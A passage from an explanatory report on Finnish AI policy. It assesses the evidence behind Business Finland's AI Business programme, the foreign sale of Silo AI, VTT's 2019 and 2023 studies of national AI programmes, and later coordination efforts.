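There was also no comparison group of similar companies without funding. Business Finland chose companies that wanted to grow and sell abroad, and many of them would probably have increased their exports anyway. The count also starts before the campaign and ends in 2020, when some projects were still running. The evaluators thought it too early to expect significant effects on exports, so they did not request the available figures for individual companies, which could at least have separated the growth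 of existing companies from the arrival of new ones.

The evaluators surveyed participants, and 18 of 204 funded organisations replied. Over half of the respondents thought the programme had had a moderate or significant effect on their exports. But half said they would have done the development work without it, with a smaller budget or a different approach, and only one said the work would have been impossible. With so few replies, each respondent counts for almost 6%, and satisfied participants may have been more likely to answer.

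The programme also did less to promote exports than it had planned. It was short of staff, and its head ran it alone from March to August 2020. Survey respondents mostly chose insight into digital trends, better financing for research and development, and stronger ties with partners as the programme's main effects. Very few chose new partnerships in target markets or easier access to customers.

Johannesson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the programme had "largely met" its aims for international business and high-value jobs. Their evidence does not support such a firm conclusion. The SMEs grew quickly as a group and the few respondents found the programme useful, but the evidence cannot show how much of the growth would have happened without public money.

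### Foreign buyers and Silo AI

Early foreign purchases of Finnish AI companies may also weaken the programme's long-term results. The programme's head told the evaluators that successful companies were being sold abroad, which made it harder to create lasting high-value jobs and international business in Finland. The evaluators called this effect "unanticipated", though VTT had recommended in 2017 that successful companies be kept in Finnish ownership. The programme's final report urged Business Finland to address the problem in later programmes.

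The best-known sale is that of Silo AI, an AI company founded in Finland in 2017. The American chipmaker AMD bought it in 2024 for about EUR 615 million, according to *Tekoälyn tila Suomessa* (2025), a review of AI in Finland by AI Finland and Business Finland. That is more than two and a half times the total volume of the AI Business programme.

Silo AI ran the AI accelerator that the 2017 strategy had proposed, and 44 companies joined it. Silo AI's co-founder Tero Ojanperä was an expert in the AI 4.0 sub-groups. VTT, RISE and TNO said Business Finland's start funding played a significant role in Silo AI becoming the largest specialised AI consultancy in the Nordic countries. That funding came from an instrument separate from AI Business, so it does not show that Silo AI took part in the programme.

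The sale also doesn't fit the evaluators' concern perfectly. Silo AI was seven years old and already large for its field, so it was not an early-stage company. A foreign owner also doesn't necessarily move jobs abroad. AI Finland and Business Finland treated the sale as proof that Finnish expertise was competitive, and their list of startups includes foreign-owned companies that still have significant operations in Finland. The evaluators did not count the companies sold or the jobs moved abroad, so the size of the problem is unknown.

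A shortage of growth funding may partly explain such sales. According to the same review, Finnish AI startups can get early public funding fairly easily, but Finland lags behind Sweden in attracting large investment rounds. Peter Sarlin, another co-founder of Silo AI, wrote in the review that Finland needed more patient capital and growth funding, especially for later-stage companies.

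## What did VTT's own studies conclude, and how far can they be relied on?

VTT led two studies of AI in Finland, both edited by Heikki Ailisto. The first, completed in 2019, found that Finnish AI skills were good by international standards. The second, from 2023, found that the two national AI programmes had drawn attention to AI but had very little direct effect. The criticism of the programmes is fairly credible, partly because it came from people who had taken part in them. Both studies also recommended more money for applied research. The evidence for this recommendation is weaker, and VTT would receive some of the money.

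### The 2019 competence study

In early 2018 the Prime Minister's Office commissioned a study of what Finland could and could not do in AI. The results appeared the following January in *Tekoälyn kokonaiskuva ja kansallinen osaamiskartoitus* (Ailisto, Neuvonen and colleagues, 2019). Four of the eight project members came from VTT, and the others from Aalto University, Etla and Silo AI. Sixteen civil servants oversaw the work.

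The team divided AI into ten areas of competence and gave each a research score, where 1 is the average for the 50 countries that publish most in the area.

| Area | Research score | Use in companies and public administration |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 1.32 | Wide |
| Perception and situational awareness | 1.24 | Some, with a few technology companies |
| Natural language and cognition | 1.36 | Little so far |
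| Interaction with people | 1.20 | Few companies, some of them important |
| Digital skills at work, problem-solving and computational creativity | 1.34 | Very few companies |
| Machine learning | 1.29 | Growing |
| Whole systems and their effects | 1.20 | Some attention in public administration |
| Computing environments and platforms | 1.18 | Fairly wide |
| Robotics and machine automation | 1.19 | Wide |
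| Ethics, regulation and law | 1.87 | Public administration widely aware of the problems |

For AI research as a whole, Finland scored 1.10 and came 17th, between South Korea and Austria. To get the score, the team calculated the share of each country's 2013–2017 AI articles that appeared in the top 10% of journals, using three different journal rankings, and averaged the results.

The score therefore measures the standing of the journals, not the quality of the articles. The team chose it because recent articles have not had time to collect citations, but it produces some odd results: Slovakia came sixth, ahead of the United States in 11th place, and Switzerland came 20th, although its articles from 2008–2015 averaged by far the most citations among the 15 European countries the team compared. Finland was fifth in that comparison, with 12 citations per article. Both measures suggest that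 Finnish research was good but not among the very best, though Finland's exact rank of 17th on the journal score means little.

The scores for individual areas need even more caution. Finland's best result, in ethics and law, is based on 25 publications. All ten area scores are also higher than the overall score of 1.10, probably because the team used its own keyword searches to find publications in each area but a ready-made database category for the total.

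Finland produced about 0.5% of the world's AI publications. The team treated this as a sign that the country could achieve little by working on the same topics as everyone else, although 0.5% is about seven times Finland's share of the world's population.

### Companies and universities

The evidence on companies is more limited. The team used an existing survey of how companies use digital technology, interviewed seven companies (nine, according to the abstract), and searched LinkedIn for employees with job titles related to data or AI. It compared large Finnish companies in five industries with competitors abroad.

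The Finnish companies generally came out ahead. At the lift manufacturer Kone, for example, 0.26% of the employees on LinkedIn had such titles, against 0.08% at its American competitor Otis. But Kone's lead almost disappears when the figures are calculated as a share of all employees (0.09% against 0.08%). The American chain Target was slightly ahead of both Finnish retailers on that measure. The team warned that companies differ in how they use LinkedIn, and the results may reflect those differences as much as skills.

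The interviews were more useful for showing what held companies back. Many lacked suitable data, or had it scattered across separate systems. They also struggled to bring together people who understood the business, the IT systems and the analysis. As a result, companies ran trials that never grew into large-scale use.

For education, the team surveyed and interviewed universities and universities of applied sciences. Universities offered courses in all ten areas, and a few let students choose AI as their main subject.

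### Ten recommendations

Ailisto and colleagues made ten recommendations:

1. Write a clear national strategy for research and innovation in AI, and reduce the work of applying for funding.
2. Move research from crowded mainstream topics to narrow specialities.
3. Make better use of data.
4. Plan international cooperation, including an international doctoral programme in AI.
5. Give universities and research institutes direct funding for applied research.
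6. Open higher-education courses to everyone.
7. Let AI make decisions now, starting with minor ones.
8. Make it easier for people to move between companies and research.
9. Include AI in the digitalisation plans of companies and public bodies.
10. Hire more foreign experts in companies.

The first and fifth proposals would change how the state pays for research. According to the study, experienced researchers spent most of their time seeking funding, and the drawbacks of competing for grants already outweighed the benefits. The team gave no figures for either claim. It proposed larger grants and more core funding for universities and research institutes, which would include VTT.

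The fifth recommendation was that the state give Business Finland enough money to restart a type of funding for applied research led by universities and research institutes. This funding had ended in 2016, and the team wrote, again without giving figures, that most research groups in applied technology had shrunk since then.

The second recommendation resembles VTT's 2017 advice to concentrate on a few strengths, but its suggestions were more specific, such as methods for the Finnish language and research on making algorithms transparent. The team also thought that deep neural networks, which were behind most recent progress, might soon go out of fashion, and that older methods based on explicit symbols could return. The forecast was wrong about neural networks, which are still the basis of the leading models. But the team also considered transfer learning promising, and this technique, in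 which a model applies what it has learned from one task to another, has become central to AI.

In its seventh and boldest recommendation, the team argued that debates about large ethical questions, such as autonomous weapons, were delaying harmless uses of AI. Finland might not let a driverless car travel alone from Rovaniemi to Helsinki, but it could let one drive slowly across a car park to meet a shopper at the door. Experience with small decisions would then help lawmakers loosen or tighten the rules.

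The study is inconsistent about how new this would be. According to one chapter, algorithms already make a significant share of tax and social-security decisions, but according to another, the law hardly lets an algorithm make a final decision. "Algorithm" may mean simple programmed rules in the first chapter and AI that learns from data in the second, but the study does not draw that distinction.

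*Finnish AI Competences and How to Make Them Stronger* (Ailisto, Neuvonen and colleagues, 2019), a policy brief published a month later, cut the list to five key recommendations: the strategy, the specialities, the open courses, the early use of algorithms and the digitalisation plans. Applied-research funding was not among them, so VTT did not push its own financial interest as hard as it could have.

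### The 2023 comparison

Four years later, VTT, RISE and TNO compared AI policy in their three countries, with Finland as the main case. They used public documents, country indexes, investment data and interviews with six people.

| Interviewee | Position | Part in the programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Outi Keski-Äijö | Business Finland | Ran AI Business |
| Heikki Mannila | Aalto University, former head of the Academy of Finland | Age of AI sub-group |
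| Petri Myllymäki | University of Helsinki, vice director of FCAI | AI 4.0 sub-group |
| Tero Ojanperä | Silo AI | Background discussions for Age of AI |
| Rasmus Roiha | Finnish Software and E-business Association | Both national programmes |
| Samuli Savo | Stora Enso | Led sub-groups in both |

The interviewees credited the national programmes, especially Age of AI, with putting AI on decision-makers' agenda. They thought this had probably sped up the use of AI somewhat. But the programmes had not produced a coherent policy that could guide public authorities, let alone companies. The final reports were "rather abstract" and not binding.

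Some problems came from how the ministry organised the work. Each new cabinet started its programme from scratch. The groups spent so long on analysis that their results risked being out of date by the time they were published. Members were chosen somewhat arbitrarily, often from an "inner circle". The most serious problem was that nobody had the money or the duty to carry out the recommendations, or to check whether anyone else had done so.

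VTT and its partners said Finland had missed opportunities as a result. For example, the government could have required public administration and health care to adopt AI systems that work together, or used public procurement to encourage new uses of AI. Instead, many authorities ran isolated trials.

The indexes add little to this, because a country's rank does not measure the effect of a particular programme. In Stanford University's AI Vibrancy index, Finland was 22nd in 2017, 16th in 2019 and 20th in 2021. VTT and its partners suggested, plausibly, that Finland had invested in AI but that other countries had too.

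### Sweden and the Netherlands

Sweden's government published an AI policy statement in 2018 that, like the Finnish programmes, was non-binding and had no money of its own. The main difference was that a private funder, the Wallenberg foundation, had committed about EUR 500 million over 15 years to WASP, an existing research programme that links academic research to the needs of Sweden's main export industries. Public funding specifically for AI was smaller than in Finland and included about EUR 9 million over five years from the innovation agency to AI Sweden, a centre meant to connect scattered projects. Swedish authorities paid for such work from their existing budgets, so it went through the usual audits and evaluations.

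The Dutch government published its strategy in 2019 and left much of the work to the Netherlands AI Coalition, a partnership of companies, researchers and public bodies. The coalition began with 65 members and EUR 23.5 million from the government, and had 250 members by 2021. Its investment programme, AiNed, was originally planned at EUR 2.1 billion and later received EUR 204.5 million for a first phase, mainly for applied research. The Dutch also deliberately included civil society, whereas the Finnish programmes drew on a narrower group.

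The Dutch model is closest to what VTT and its partners recommended for Finland, because it has a lasting organisation and money for applied research. However, they reported that the Netherlands still had a significant gap between AI research and its use. AiNed had chosen its first projects only in 2022, so it was too early to tell whether the model worked.

VTT and its partners made four main recommendations for Finland:

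- Treat AI as one of several technologies that affect each other, along with quantum computing, 6G and others.
- Make a specific body responsible for each recommendation in a national programme, give it resources, and follow up the results.
- Put more money into applied research, to connect academic work with industry.
- Replace some small, separate projects with larger ones that have a common goal.

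### Does Finland have an applied-research gap?

The "gap" in the third recommendation is between the Academy of Finland's funding for basic research and Business Finland's funding for work close to a company's products. Research that tests whether a new method could work in a factory may be too practical for the Academy and too uncertain for Business Finland. By 2023, Business Finland had introduced "co-research" funding for such work, but only on a limited scale.

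VTT and its partners partly blamed the gap for Finnish software companies making little use of Finnish AI research. But they also reported good cooperation between AI researchers and the machinery, pharmaceutical and chemical industries. All these industries deal with the same two funders, so a lack of funding cannot be the whole explanation.

The comparison also found that software companies mostly used tools from American and Chinese technology giants, and that their managers knew little about AI. European software companies were too small, and their home markets too divided, for them to pay for developing such tools themselves. The 2019 study added that researchers who left for a company fell behind in their academic careers, and that companies needed answers faster than universities could provide them. More money for applied research might help with some of this, but it would not change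 how universities promote people.

The 2019 study also found that Finnish companies and researchers published together more than the international average, though less than in leading countries such as Switzerland and Israel. Finland may therefore have had a gap, but not an unusually large one.

Some support comes from outside VTT, though not all of it is independent. Keski-Äijö told the AI Business evaluators that universities lacked suitable funding, but was also interviewed for both of VTT's studies. An expert panel gave FCAI good marks in 2021, and the centre met its targets for publications and work with companies but fell short on patents and startups. This is consistent with research results being slow to reach the market, but it does not show that funding was the reason.

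### VTT as judge of its own programmes

VTT staff were in the working groups of both programmes it criticised in 2023. Ailisto's biography in the comparison mentions his seat on FCAI's steering group, but not his membership of an AI 4.0 sub-group. RISE and TNO had similar ties. The Swedish government had given RISE about EUR 7 million over four years to promote digital services, and one of the TNO authors had led a working group in the Dutch coalition.

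The choice of interviewees is a bigger weakness. All six had worked on the programmes or on AI Business, and none came from the ministry that ran the two national programmes. The head of AI Business was interviewed, and that programme was judged a success. This may simply be because AI Business had money to spend, but the ministry might have disputed some of the criticism. The comparison also merges similar statements without naming who made them, so readers cannot tell whether one person or all six made a criticism.

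On the other hand, people rarely invent faults in their own work, and members of an "inner circle" have little to gain from complaining that it was too small. The most important criticism is also easy to check: neither national programme had the money or the power to carry out its recommendations. The AI 4.0 steering group itself asked for a permanent roundtable to follow up its plan.

The judgement on results is less certain. VTT and its partners noted that nobody had evaluated either national programme, and six interviews cannot replace an evaluation. They published four months after AI 4.0's final report, too soon to know what effect its recommendations would have.

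The calls for applied-research funding deserve the most caution. As an applied research institute with 130 AI experts in 2019, VTT could see the problem better than most, but it was also well placed to win the money. One of the eight interviews on research for the 2019 study was with Kalle Kantola of VTT.

### A second opinion on coordination

In 2021 the ETAIROS research project on AI ethics, funded by the Academy's Strategic Research Council, had reached a similar conclusion about coordination. Its *Suomeen tarvitaan koordinoitu, vastuullisuutta korostava tekoälypolitiikka* ("Finland needs a coordinated AI policy that emphasises responsibility") drew on interviews with public- and private-sector decision-makers. It concluded that no Finnish body was clearly responsible for coordinating AI, and that the many pilot projects were poorly connected to national programmes.

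VTT was one of the six members of the ETAIROS consortium, so this support is not fully independent. It is still better evidence than another report by VTT alone, because the other five members included four universities.

ETAIROS proposed a national advisory council on AI, perhaps attached to the government's Economic Council, to shape policy, coordinate it and monitor the results. It pointed out that France had appointed a national coordinator in 2018 and that Britain had both a government office and a council for AI. It also proposed a growth programme for AI, but did not single out applied research for more funding.

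The project put Finland's public AI funding at about EUR 215 million, compared it with the EUR 1.5 billion that France planned to invest by 2022, and concluded that Finland was not spending enough to stay in the lead. But France has about 12 times as many people, so on these figures Finland was spending more per person.

The 2019 study and ETAIROS both described Finland as too cautious about AI, but they differed on how to start using it. In the 2019 study, Ailisto and colleagues wanted to try AI in small decisions and learn from the results. ETAIROS wanted benefits and risks assessed first, because a technology's effects are hard to undo once it is in use. The two approaches are compatible for something like a self-driving car moving slowly across a car park. They conflict more over decisions about welfare benefits, where a mistake that looks small to the authority may leave someone unable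 to pay their rent.

### Finnish AI policy since 2023

The government has since followed part of the advice on responsibility. Its 2024–2026 coordination project put two ministries in charge of AI coordination. Neither was the economic affairs ministry, which had led both earlier programmes. The project's tasks also included considering a national coordinator like the French one.

That is clearer than before, but it covers only half of what VTT and its partners had asked for. The project's tasks did not include funding anything or requiring specific authorities to carry out specific measures.

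By summer 2026 Finland also had a plan, headed by a national AI model, to concentrate national resources on reviving its industry, according to Computer Weekly's *Finland bets industrial recovery on health AI, maths and quantum* (2026). VTT had recommended concentrating resources since 2017, but so had many others. Getting companies to use AI remained a concern, according to a survey reported the same month in Computer Weekly's *Finland drives AI growth amid low take-up concerns* (2026).

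There is little sign that new money has narrowed the applied-research gap in AI. The research part of VTT's state grant grew by 14% between 2023 and 2025, and VTT can use it for many kinds of applied work, but none of the temporary funding that VTT singled out was for an AI programme. Business Finland plans to reform its programmes around selected growth areas, which could help if AI is one of them and research institutes can apply.

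VTT now seems to act mainly as an expert and research provider in AI policy, while ministries lead the coordination. Its new chip and quantum hub fits its 2023 advice to look beyond AI, but does not directly address the shortage of applied AI research that VTT described.
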